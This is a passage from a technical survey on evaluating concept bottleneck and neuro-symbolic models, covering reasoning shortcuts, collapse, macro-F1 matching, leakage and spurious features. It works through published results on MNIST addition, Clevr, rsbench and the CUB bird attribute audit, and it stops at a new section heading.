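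All scores in a row of results should come from the same matching. Otherwise, an evaluator could report an accuracy of 0.75 and a macro-F1 of 0.59 for the shapes, although neither matching gives both. Any scores from a many-to-one matching belong in a separate row.

Results also vary with the random seed, so evaluators usually train several models and report the mean and standard deviation. Bortolotti and colleagues used five seeds in 2025. A mean alone can be misleading. In the task with four binary digits, the solutions with perfect labels have a concept accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Five runs could average 50% because all five scored 50%, or because two scored 100%, two scored 0% and one scored 50%. The standard deviation would be 0 in the first case and 50 percentage points in the second. For the neuro-symbolic model on this task, the rsbench paper gives a standard deviation of 6 points,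 too small for any of its five runs to have got all the digits right. With so few runs, it is best to list each run's score.

The spread over seeds doesn't include the uncertainty from a small test set, because every model is usually tested on the same images. The model found 3 of 20 triangles, a recall of 15%, but with only 20 triangles the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 36%. Macro-F1 gives this uncertain result the same weight as the result for the 50 circles. The evaluator should state how many test images show each state. If some states are rare, the evaluator should also give a confidence interval for macro-F1, for example by resampling the test images many times and recomputing the score.

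## What models trained without concept labels score

In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model on task labels alone and scored their concepts against withheld concept labels. On digit addition, where a perfect fit to the task labels requires correct concepts, most models recovered the digits. On predicting whether the sum was odd or even, and on a task with rendered scenes, most models got nearly every task label right, but none reached a concept F1 of 0.5.

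The models differ mainly in their inference layers:

- DeepProbLog (DPL) receives the true rule and applies it with probabilistic logic.
- A second version of DPL learns the rule as a truth table, which lists a label for every combination of concepts.
- Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL) also learns a truth table, but uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.
- BEARS combines several concept extractors with one learned truth table.
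- The CBM learns a weight for every pair of predicted digits.
- A self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes new weights for each input and also learns to reconstruct the image from its concepts.

The scores are averages over five seeds. Each digit task had 42,000 training pairs and 6,000 test pairs, and both sets included all 100 combinations of digits.

### Digit addition

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Inference-layer F1 |
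|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL, given rule | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | – |
| CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| DSL | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| DPL, learned rule | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| BEARS | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

The CBM and DSL were trained without concept labels or the addition rule, yet they learned to tell the digits apart and to add them. Their states were numbered arbitrarily before matching. In one CBM, state 0 stood for the digit 4 and state 4 stood for the digit 9, so the inference layer output 8 when both images were in state 0 and 18 when both were in state 4.

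BEARS and the second version of DPL also got more labels wrong, so their lower concept scores may only mean that some runs had not fully learned the task. SENN, however, predicted labels well, but its concept accuracy was mediocre. The guarantee for addition doesn't cover SENN, because its weights change with the input and can compensate for a wrong digit.

Without the extra loss term that encourages it to use all its states, the CBM had a lower concept F1 (0.74) and an inference-layer F1 of 0.37. It identified 80% of digits correctly, so if errors on the two digits were independent, it would get both right in 64% of pairs. It still got 98% of the sums right. The inference layer must therefore have used information in the extractor's probabilities that is lost when an evaluator keeps only the most probable digit.

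### Why the same scores recur on parity

When the label is only whether the sum is odd, the scores look very different:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Collapse | Inference-layer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL, given rule | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| CBM | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| DSL | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| DPL, learned rule | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
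| BEARS | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| SENN | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

An extractor that distinguishes only odd digits from even ones has a concept F1 of 0.07. Its collapse is 0.80 because it uses only 2 of 10 states. It gets 20% of the digits right, and a learned inference layer on top of it has an F1 of about 0.5.

The published concept F1 of 0.07 follows from matching each state to a single digit. Suppose the test set has 1,200 images of each digit, and the extractor outputs state A for every odd digit and state B for every even one. One-to-one matching can pair A with only one odd digit, say 1, and B with only one even digit, say 0. State A holds 6,000 images, including all 1,200 images of a 1, so the F1 for 1 is 2 × 1,200 / (1,200 + 6,000) = 1/3. The F1 for 0 is the same. The other eight digits have an F1 of 0, so macro-F1 is (1/3 + 1/3) / 10 = 0.067, which rounds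 to 0.07.

Accuracy can be slightly above 0.20 because the digits are not equally common. About 11% of MNIST images are 1s, and the matching favours the most common digit in each group.

By the same calculation, if an extractor merges m equally common states into one, the matched state has an F1 of 2/(m + 1) and the rest have 0. For example, merging ten digits into five pairs gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, an accuracy of 0.50 and a collapse of 0.50.

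Training seems to strongly favour the two-state solution. There are about 834 million ways to assign ten digits to ten states without putting an odd and an even digit in the same state, and a learned inference layer can get every label right with any of them. Only 90 of them use just two states, so a random choice would almost never be one of those. Yet DSL and the second version of DPL had a collapse of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. In one CBM, the part of the inference layer in use had shrunk to the XOR of two states.

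The CBM's averages probably include a failed run. Its label F1 was 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is what four runs at 0.99 and one at 0.54 would give. The label loss also fits this explanation, with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1.04. For five non-negative numbers, a standard deviation twice the mean implies that one number makes up nearly the whole total. The failed run is weak evidence about shortcuts because that model never learned the task, so the evaluator should report its concept scores separately.

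Merged states account for only part of the error in the table. If the true states are equally common, accuracy after one-to-one matching can't exceed 1 minus the collapse, because each predicted state can match only one digit. DSL is at that limit. DPL with the given rule could have reached 0.64 but got 0.47, and BEARS could have reached 0.78 but got 0.28. These models used more states but didn't assign them consistently to particular digits. In BEARS, this may be because the training encourages the extractors to differ from one another. SENN used almost every state and still got nearly half the digits wrong.

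### Rendered scenes and real driving

The Clevr images show two to four objects and belong to three classes. One class has a large cube and a large cylinder, another a small metal cube and a small sphere, and another a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. Bortolotti and colleagues report results for the three models that fitted the training labels well:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Inference-layer F1 |
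|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL, given rule | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | – |
| CBM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| DPL, learned rule | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The task's rules mention only blue and yellow, so a model has little reason to learn the other six colours. If a model recognised blue and yellow, merged the other six and made no other mistakes, its average F1 would be 0.29 over the eight colours, assuming they were equally common, but still 0.62 over all 15 states of colour, shape, material and size. The published scores are far below 0.62, so the models must also have confused shapes, materials or sizes.

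Random guesses among three classes would score an F1 of about 0.33, far above the inference layer's 0.01. This suggests a systematic error, either in the layer or in the translation of true concepts into the model's states.

The researchers also tested DPL and a CBM on BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset. Concept F1 was almost the same, 0.44 for DPL and 0.43 for the CBM, but collapse was 0.88 for DPL and only 0.06 for the CBM. Neither model had learned the task well, with label F1 at 0.69 for DPL and 0.62 for the CBM. We therefore can't attribute the low concept F1 to reasoning shortcuts alone, and the researchers suggest that the CBM's low collapse may result from incomplete training.

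### Scores on rsbench

In the 2024 rsbench paper, Bortolotti and colleagues compared models that got their concepts in three ways. DPL and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which uses fuzzy logic, received the true rule and no concept labels. The CBM received concept labels for some states. The last two models, an ordinary network and a network that used CLIP's image features, had no concept outputs, so after training the researchers extracted concepts from them with TCAV, which uses example images to find a direction for each concept in a network's internal activations.

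They tested all five on three tasks:

- MNAdd-EvenOdd is the 16-pair version of digit addition, in which no pair mixes odd and even digits.
- Kand-Logic shows groups of coloured shapes, and the label is whether all the groups follow the same pattern, such as having three different colours.
- SDD-OIA is the synthetic driving task.

Each cell gives label F1, concept F1 and collapse, averaged over ten seeds on test data like the training data:

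| Model | Source of concepts | MNAdd-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | true rule | 0.94, 0.06, 0.61 | 0.87, 0.25, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.49, 0.86 |
| LTN | true rule | 0.66, 0.05, 0.70 | 0.77, 0.35, 0.00 | 0.82, 0.46, 0.81 |
| CBM | some concept labels | 0.89, 0.44, 0.09 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.68 |
| Ordinary network | TCAV | 0.57, 0.07, 0.29 | 0.72, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.93, 0.44, 0.43 |
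| CLIP features | TCAV | 0.62, 0.04, 0.48 | 0.99, 0.32, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.43, 0.23 |

On MNAdd-EvenOdd, DPL has a label F1 of 0.94 but a concept F1 of 0.06, which is lower than the 0.10 expected from random guesses among ten digits. Such a low score is typical of a model that misidentifies digits according to a fixed rule, such as exchanging odd digits for even ones, which makes every digit wrong.

On Kand-Logic, the network with CLIP features scored 0.99 on label F1 but only 0.32 on concept F1. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on concepts, since shapes and colours have three states each. The CBM had the highest concept F1 but the lowest label F1, at 0.36. Always giving the same answer would score 0.33 on labels if both classes are equally common. The researchers attribute the CBM's low label score to an inference layer that was too simple for the pattern.

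Low collapse in the last two rows is weak evidence because TCAV can add noise to the extracted concepts, making a model appear to use more states than it does.

### Diagnosing a model from its scores

Label F1 comes first, because low concept scores mean something different in a model that has not learned the task. An evaluator can then compare concept F1 with chance and use the other scores to narrow down the cause:

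| Scores | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low labels, low concepts | The model has not learned the task | Look at each run separately |
| Low labels, better concepts | The inference layer is too simple or poorly trained | Train a more flexible layer on the same predicted concepts |
| High labels, low concepts, high collapse | Merged states | Look for several true states in one column of the confusion matrix |
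| High labels, concepts below chance, fixed rule | Swapped states | Match the states as a test, and see whether the score jumps |
| High labels, low concepts, low collapse | Swapped states, inconsistent outputs, or mergers hidden by stray outputs | Recompute collapse, counting only states that the model predicts for at least 1% of images |
| High labels, high concepts, low inference-layer F1 | A rule that is wrong for some combinations | Score familiar and unfamiliar combinations separately |
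| Labels better than the predicted states allow | Extra information in the probabilities | Replace the probabilities with definite states before the inference layer, and recompute label accuracy |

Several causes can occur together. On digit addition, for example, the CBM without the extra loss term had a low inference-layer F1 because the layer relied on probabilities, while the test uses definite states.

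### Extra loss terms and partial concept labels

Bortolotti and colleagues then tried to improve the CBM's concepts on parity. They tested three extra loss terms that need no concept labels:

- Entropy maximisation rewards a model for using all its states about equally often over the dataset.
- Reconstruction makes a second network redraw the image from the concepts and a description of its style.
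- Contrastive learning gives an image and its cropped or blurred copies similar concept outputs, and gives different images different ones.

None of them improved concept F1 or inference-layer F1, even in combination. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, so the model used more states, but this didn't make the states correspond to digits.

Each term can be satisfied without learning the concepts, which may explain this. An extractor can satisfy the entropy term by giving each of five "odd" states a probability of 0.2 for every odd digit, and doing the same with five "even" states for even digits. It then uses all ten states equally and gets every label right, but doesn't distinguish 3 from 7. The proof that reconstruction prevents mergers assumes that the style description is independent of the concepts, but in practice a network could store the digit's shape in that description. Contrastive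 learning can separate images by handwriting as well as by digit.

Training the inference layer on the true rule didn't help either. The parity extractor also gets every label right with that rule, so correcting the layer doesn't cause the extractor to change.

Concept labels helped, but an average score can exaggerate how much they help with unlabelled concepts. The researchers labelled two digits at a time, starting with 3 and 4. An extractor that outputs 3 for every odd digit and 4 for every even one agrees with all those labels, but its concept F1 is only 0.07. Once 0 and 1 are also labelled, an extractor can recognise those two and still call every other odd digit 3 and every other even digit 4. Its concept F1 rises to 0.28, although it recognises none of the unlabelled digits.

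Labels can also improve the concepts without improving the rule. On addition, a CBM with full concept labels for 20% of the digit pairs had a concept F1 of 0.99 but an inference-layer F1 of 0.67, compared with an inference-layer F1 of 1.00 for the CBM without concept labels. When both were trained without the entropy term, concept F1 was 0.48 for the CBM with labels and 0.74 for the one without.

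### One labelled image per digit

A single labelled image of each state can help much more when the method uses it throughout training. For each training example, the method of Galván-López and colleagues keeps several combinations of concepts that would give the correct label. It scores each combination by how closely the example's images resemble the labelled ones, then trains the extractor towards the best combinations. For instance, if two digits add up to 10, nine pairs are possible, and the labelled images help to choose among them.

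The researchers tested this on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, using 300 boards for training. The label is whether a board is valid. They compared it with soft grounding, which also searches for combinations that fit the label but has no labelled images, and with the prototype method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia. The last column is a rough calculation of how many boards a model should get right, given its digit accuracy:

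| Method | Digit accuracy | Board accuracy | Expected board accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding | 31.8% | 75.8% | 50% |
| Earlier prototype method | 98.8% | 91.2% | 91% |
| New method | 98.6% | 89.8% | 90% |
| New method without prototypes | 90.0% | 59.9% | 59% |
| New method with only one combination kept | 73.0% | 50.6% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that half the boards are valid and that digit errors are independent. A valid board is classified as valid only if the model reads all 16 digits correctly, and an invalid board nearly always still looks invalid when the model misreads a digit. With digit accuracy a, expected board accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × a¹⁶.

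This agrees closely with the published results except for soft grounding, which got far more boards right than its digit accuracy would predict. Misnamed digits could explain the difference, because a valid board remains valid if a model calls every 1 a 3 and every 3 a 1. To get 75.8% of the boards right, soft grounding would have to sort about 96% of the digits consistently, whatever it called them. A model that sorted four digits perfectly but named them at random would have an average digit accuracy of 25%. The rise from 32% to 99% with labelled images therefore probably overstates how much they helped the model tell digits apart, because they also taught it the names. Matching soft grounding's states to digits before scoring would show how much of the rise came from learning the names.

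On Kand-Logic, the new method reached a concept F1 of 0.79, and the earlier prototype method reached 0.82. In rsbench, models trained without concept labels scored 0.25 to 0.35, though with different networks and training set-ups. On dashcam images, Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that prototypes more than doubled the best baseline's concept F1 and cut collapse by more than half.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

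Labels from vision-language models cost much less than human labels, but CBMs trained on them often have poor concepts. In 2026, Debole and colleagues scored several CBMs against human labels on four datasets: rendered 3D shapes (Shapes3d), celebrity faces (CelebA), skin lesions (Derma) and birds (CUB).

Three of the CBMs used no human concept labels. LaBo feeds CLIP's similarity scores between images and concept descriptions directly into its inference layer, LF-CBM learns to reproduce such scores, and VLG-CBM learns from an object detector that takes text as input. The researchers' own model, VH-CBM, combines a vision-language model with human labels for 340 images. The table gives concept F1, with label F1 in brackets. The last column is the approximate concept F1 of always answering "absent", calculated from how common the concepts are.

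| Dataset | CBM, all human labels | CBM, 340 images | LaBo | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM | VH-CBM with CLIP | Always "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.77 (0.94) | 0.56 (0.76) | 0.57 (0.96) | 0.54 (0.49) | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.46 |
| CelebA | 0.77 (0.96) | 0.60 (0.90) | 0.55 (0.98) | 0.58 (0.99) | 0.54 (0.98) | 0.69 (0.98) | 0.44 |
| Derma | 0.65 (0.68) | 0.56 (0.65) | 0.42 (0.57) | 0.42 (0.51) | 0.42 (0.43) | 0.67 (0.67) | 0.47 |
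| CUB | 0.86 (0.69) | 0.70 (0.63) | 0.56 (0.27) | 0.48 (0.67) | 0.79 (0.60) | 0.82 (0.80) | 0.44 |

LF-CBM's label predictions on CelebA were near-perfect, but its concept predictions were only moderately better than a constant answer. On skin lesions, all three models without human concept labels did worse than the constant answer. An ordinary CBM with 340 human-labelled images beat all three on every dataset except CUB, where VLG-CBM did better.

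VH-CBM did better still, but it had an advantage in how its labels were chosen. After the first 40 images, it received labels for the concepts it predicted with the least certainty, while the ordinary CBM received labels for randomly chosen images. The researchers report that VH-CBM also beat the competing methods when its labels were chosen at random.

The quality of the machine labels varies greatly between datasets. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues compared them with human labels. For the birds, the object detector behind VLG-CBM had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On the rendered shapes, its precision was only 0.18, perhaps because such images were rare in its training data. Another vision-language model, LLaVA, had a precision of 0.92 on the birds, but the prompt included the name of the species, so its answers could have been based partly on information about the species from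 its training. Since the human labels are also the same for every bird of a species, high agreement with them doesn't show that LLaVA detected the attributes in the photographs.

The two papers report very different AUCs for the same kinds of model. For LF-CBM on the rendered shapes, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues reported 0.31 in 2025, which would be worse than random ordering, while Debole and colleagues reported 0.72 in 2026. The figures may differ because the lower one is the area under a precision–recall curve, for which chance level is the share of images with the concept, about 0.14 here. AUCs from the two papers should not be compared until the difference is explained.

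## Why a high concept score does not rule out reliance on a spurious feature

Concept accuracy measures how well an extractor's outputs match the true concepts, but not how the extractor produced those outputs. On digit addition, the best models trained without concept labels reached a concept F1 of 0.99, but MNIST images show a digit on a plain background, so an extractor has little besides the digit to use. Photographs contain many other features, such as zebra crossings, which an extractor can use in place of the pedestrians themselves.

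### The agreement rate

Suppose a test set has 1,000 dashcam images. In 950 of them, a crossing and a pedestrian are either both present or both absent, and the other 50 contain only one of the two. An extractor that reports "pedestrian" exactly when an image contains a crossing is right in the 950 images and wrong in the other 50. Its concept accuracy is 95%, which is the agreement rate, the share of images in which the spurious feature agrees with the concept.

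An extractor that really detects pedestrians, but makes mistakes in about 5% of images of both kinds, gets the same score:

| Extractor | Correct, 950 agreeing images | Correct, 50 conflicting images | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects crossings | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Detects pedestrians, with errors | 903 | 47 | 95% |

The difference shows up only on the conflicting images. At an agreement rate of 99%, the test set would contain 10 of them, and at 100% it would contain none.

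Many extractors probably use both kinds of evidence. An extractor that is right on 98% of the agreeing images and 60% of the conflicting ones is 96.1% accurate. It scores higher than a pure crossing detector but is still wrong on 40% of the images where the crossing is misleading.

If the evaluator knows the agreement rate a, the overall accuracy A does set a minimum for the accuracy on conflicting images. Even if every error falls on a conflicting image, that accuracy is at least

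1 − (1 − A) / (1 − a).

If the concept and the spurious feature agree on 95% of images, an overall accuracy of 99% guarantees at least 80% accuracy on the conflicting images, and 97% guarantees at least 40%. An overall accuracy of 95% or less guarantees nothing about the conflicting images. To find the agreement rate, the evaluator needs labels for both the concept and the spurious feature, and the result covers only that feature. The evaluator can also measure accuracy on the conflicting images directly, but 50 images give only a rough estimate. If the extractor gets 25 of them right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%.

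The misleading cue can also be another concept. If cherries are the only fruit in a dataset, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together, and one detector can serve for both. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove a more general result. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s of their values are cues for another concept. Each cue occurs in at least a share β of the images and, when it occurs, indicates the value of the other concept correctly with probability at least 1 − α. An extractor can then predict that concept from the cues alone with an error of at most

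α + (1 − β)^s.

If the cues occur independently, the second term is the chance that an image contains none of them. With five cues, each present in half the images and right 95% of the time, the error is at most about 8%. The theorem shows that such an extractor exists, but not that training will produce it.

Relying on correlated concepts can even raise concept accuracy. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) presents this as an advantage because, if colours and digits are correlated, a model can use the colour as a second source of information about the digit. Raman and colleagues object that the output no longer indicates whether the concept itself is present, and that changes elsewhere in the image mislead the extractor more easily.

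They also show that perfect concept accuracy doesn't mean that an extractor ignores irrelevant parts of an image. They trained models on simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so the shape at one position didn't help predict the shape at another. In their comparison of network depths, every model reached 100% concept accuracy. Yet the researchers could move a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models, by changing only pixels outside the relevant position. They searched for the most damaging changes, so the result shows that irrelevant pixels can disturb these extractors, but not that the extractors rely on such pixels in ordinary images.

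### When macro-F1 helps

Macro-F1 can reveal more than accuracy if the conflicting images make up a large part of a rare state. The table shows scores for the crossing detector, always with 50 conflicting images out of 1,000:

| Images with a pedestrian | Pedestrians without a crossing | Crossings without a pedestrian | Accuracy | F1 for "pedestrian" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
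| 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Macro-F1 is as high as accuracy when half the images contain a pedestrian, but it drops when pedestrians are rare, because 25 missed pedestrians are then a quarter of the total.

The effect is largest when a rare state always appears with a misleading feature. Suppose 485 circles have a blue background, 485 squares have a green one, and all 30 triangles have a blue one. An extractor that uses only background color will label every triangle as a circle. Its accuracy is 97%, but its macro-F1 is 0.66.

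A low F1 still doesn't show what caused the errors. A pedestrian detector that fails in the dark could also miss 25 pedestrians and raise 25 false alarms, giving it the same confusion matrix as the crossing detector. Accuracy, macro-F1 and collapse are all computed from that matrix, so none of them can distinguish the two extractors.

### Shortcuts in the extractor, the scores and the inference layer

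The crossing detector has a shortcut in its concept extractor, as does a bird model that outputs "black wing" because of the background. Concept accuracy can reveal this kind of shortcut only if the test images include some where the spurious feature and the concept disagree.

Concept scores can also encode a shortcut, which is called leakage. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues' 2025 comparison of machine and human labels gives the example of a model that classifies celebrities as male or female. The model could use the score for "young" to record whether a basketball team's name is visible in the photograph. Suppose it gives young people a score of 0.95 if the name is visible and 0.80 if it isn't. Both scores count as "young", so concept accuracy stays at 100%, but the inference layer can use the difference to predict "male".

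Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept score leaks label information if it has higher mutual information with the label than the true concept does. It can leak information about other concepts in the same way. Mahinpei and colleagues found that each concept score in their models also predicted the other concepts, with an AUC above 0.6 instead of the 0.5 they expected from pure scores.

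Concept scores are a poor guide to leakage. On the rendered 3D shapes, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues report that a CBM trained on human labels had a concept AUC of 0.99 and a leakage of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. VLG-CBM had a much lower concept AUC, 0.24, but also less leakage, 0.06. Leaked information can come from a spurious feature, but it can also describe a real property of the object that the list of concepts leaves out.

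Finally, a CBM can predict every concept correctly and still base its label on spurious ones. The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In its training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, trained a CBM on this dataset using concepts from CLIP. The five most important concepts for "waterbird" included beach, sea, harbour and lake. The model identified 63.5% of birds correctly on average, but only 25.8% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that a newer kind of CBM also relied on harbour, lake, sea and tree.

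A "sea" detector that is right in every photograph has a concept accuracy of 100%, but that score doesn't show whether "sea" should count as evidence for a waterbird. Combining several scores may not help. *Clarity* (2026) proposes a single measure that combines label accuracy, concept precision and sparsity (how few concepts the inference layer uses). A layer that predicts "waterbird" from a few precise water concepts could do well on all three if the test data resemble the training data. Testing the layer on unfamiliar combinations of true concepts, such as webbed feet and a forest, is more likely to reveal this reliance on water.

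A fixed rule prevents this kind of shortcut if the rule is sound. Neuro-symbolic models that learn how to use their concepts can still pick up shortcuts, as *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) found on CLEVR-Hans, a set of rendered scenes with deliberately misleading correlations.

### Bird labels that a species lookup predicts

Saralajew and colleagues audited CUB, the bird dataset that has become the standard test for CBMs on images. They examined ordinary CBMs and concept embedding models (CEMs). A CEM also outputs a score for each concept, but it represents each concept internally as a list of numbers (16 here), which its inference layer uses.

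Researchers usually train and score these models on the class-level labels that Koh and colleagues created by majority vote. These labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so a model that recognises the species can infer them all without detecting the concepts themselves. Scoring the model against these labels cannot reveal this, whichever photographs are used.

The original labels, which a single annotator assigned to each photograph, agree with the class-level labels in only about 82% of cases. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator marked an attribute as present but the class-level label is "absent", for example because most photographs of that species don't show it. In the rest, the class-level label is "present" but the annotator didn't mark the attribute, often because the bird's pose hid it.

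The CBM and the CEM both had a concept accuracy of about 95% on class-level labels and about 81% on per-image labels. The researchers argue that a model can score far above 82% on the class-level labels only by guessing hidden attributes from the species.

That is convincing for a tail outside the frame, but 82% isn't a strict limit. A majority vote corrects some of a single annotator's mistakes, so an extractor more accurate than the annotators could score above 82% without using a shortcut. In the audit, a CBM trained on the per-image labels agreed with those labels 80% of the time and with the class-level labels 84% of the time. It may have averaged out the annotators' errors, but it could also have used cues to the species.

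### How well the true attributes identify a species

If a CBM really predicts species from the listed attributes, the true attributes should support similar accuracy. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the per-image labels, without the photograph. The best of them, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, where guessing would give 0.5%. The models that received photographs did much better:

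| Model | Species accuracy, trained on class-level labels | Species accuracy, trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| CEM | 76.9% | 67.5% |

The researchers treat 37.5% as the middle of a reference band, not a ceiling. Annotation errors make the true attributes less informative. Leaving out the annotators' less certain answers did not raise the figure. Yes-or-no labels also discard detail. "Curved beak" has the same value for a slight curve and a strong one, but a model can use the difference. Accuracy above 70% therefore does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, but it raises the question of where the extra information comes from.

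### Species information outside and inside the scores

The inference layer might use information that the concept scores don't contain. To check, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores alone, and compared it with the model's own predictions. They repeated this with scores rounded to yes or no and, for the CEM, with its internal numbers:

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on internal numbers |
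|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With per-image labels, the CEM is 15 points more accurate than its concept scores can account for, and the probe on its internal numbers recovers the whole difference. Someone who reads only those scores would therefore miss part of the basis for the CEM's predictions. The CBM's smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Its inference layer receives only the concepts, so the gaps may exist because this layer was trained together with the extractor, while the probe was trained afterwards.

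Rounding concept scores to yes or no hardly matters when a model is trained on class-level labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, because the rounded scores still identify the species. When the researchers matched a CEM's rounded scores to the closest set of class-level labels among all 200 species, they named the right species for 70.5% of photographs.

### Smaller patches

An extractor can also use the wrong part of the photograph to compute a concept score. To measure how much species information comes from outside a small area, Saralajew and colleagues replaced a network that uses the whole image with networks that compute each feature from one square patch. The photographs were 224 pixels wide and high, so a patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of the image. They trained the extractors on class-level concept labels only, then froze them and trained a probe to predict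 the species from the scores:

| Evidence available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Moving from the whole image to 33-pixel patches cuts species accuracy by 29 points, to 43%, but concept accuracy by only 5 points. That 43% is close to the 37.5% species accuracy that the true attributes supported. So concept accuracy is a weak indicator of how much other information the concept scores contain.

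Some of the lost information was legitimate, however, because shape, pattern and colouring that extends over several body parts can require a larger area to recognise. The networks may also differ in ways other than patch size, and the researchers did not test every combination of design choices. They describe the result as evidence about where species information enters, not as an exact breakdown of the model's accuracy by cause.

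Adding the species-label loss to the 33-pixel model's training had the opposite effect. The accuracy of species predictions based on its scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

The researchers also tested the effect of the scores' overall size. An ordinary CBM computes a concept score from a list of image features and a list of weights. The score rises when the two lists match more closely, but also when the features are larger overall. Removing the effect of size from both lists reduced species accuracy from 40% to 3%, while concept accuracy only fell from 83% to 82%. The researchers conclude that size carried species information, although scores with a restricted range can also be harder to train on, which may have contributed to the drop.

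### Heads used as evidence for tails

A small patch makes it possible to trace each concept score back to its source. The researchers located the 33-pixel patch with the highest score for a concept and checked whether its centre was within about 34 pixels of the correct body part. They adapted this test from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which uses the part locations that come with the bird data. They included only attributes that were present and that the model had correctly predicted:

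| Body part | Near the correct part, class-level training | Near the correct part, per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level training, the model mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, and the species determines all 112 labels. The spurious feature here is part of the bird, so evaluators who check only for misleading backgrounds would miss it.

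Per-image labels reduced this reliance on the head but did not eliminate it. A stricter test used pairs of attributes with the same description but different body parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly, and checked whether the patch for one attribute was closer to that attribute's body part than to the other's. It was closer 52% of the time with class-level training and 57% with per-image training, where chance is 50%. The low figures for tails and legs may partly reflect their small size and position at the edge of the bird. The test also leaves out wrong predictions, so it can't show what caused the false alarms.

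### Blurring the relevant part

The CEM uses the whole image, so its scores can't be traced to a patch. Instead, the researchers blurred the body part each concept describes and measured how far that concept's score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random areas and unrelated body parts.

In the 33-pixel model with class-level training, blurring the correct part lowered the score by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.28 and blurring a random area by about 0.08. The scores therefore respond to the bird, but not very specifically to the correct part. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, but blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.14. This fits the finding that the model uses the head as evidence for other parts.

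Blurring the correct part lowered the CEM's concept scores by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered them by 0.02. Yet blurring the correct part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user could not explain these changes from the concept scores, which stayed nearly constant. The two models' score drops are not directly comparable, because the models differ in network, score scale and image cropping. Only the differences between kinds of blur within each model are informative.

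The audit covers one dataset and didn't test whether correcting a concept improves the prediction. The models it examined were also trained with concept labels. For a CBM trained on species labels alone, class-level attributes would be an even weaker test. Suppose one of the CBM's unnamed outputs is active for exactly the species labeled "black wing". Matching would name that output "black wing" and give it a concept accuracy of 100%, even if it responded only to the shape of the bill.

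### Other causes of a low score

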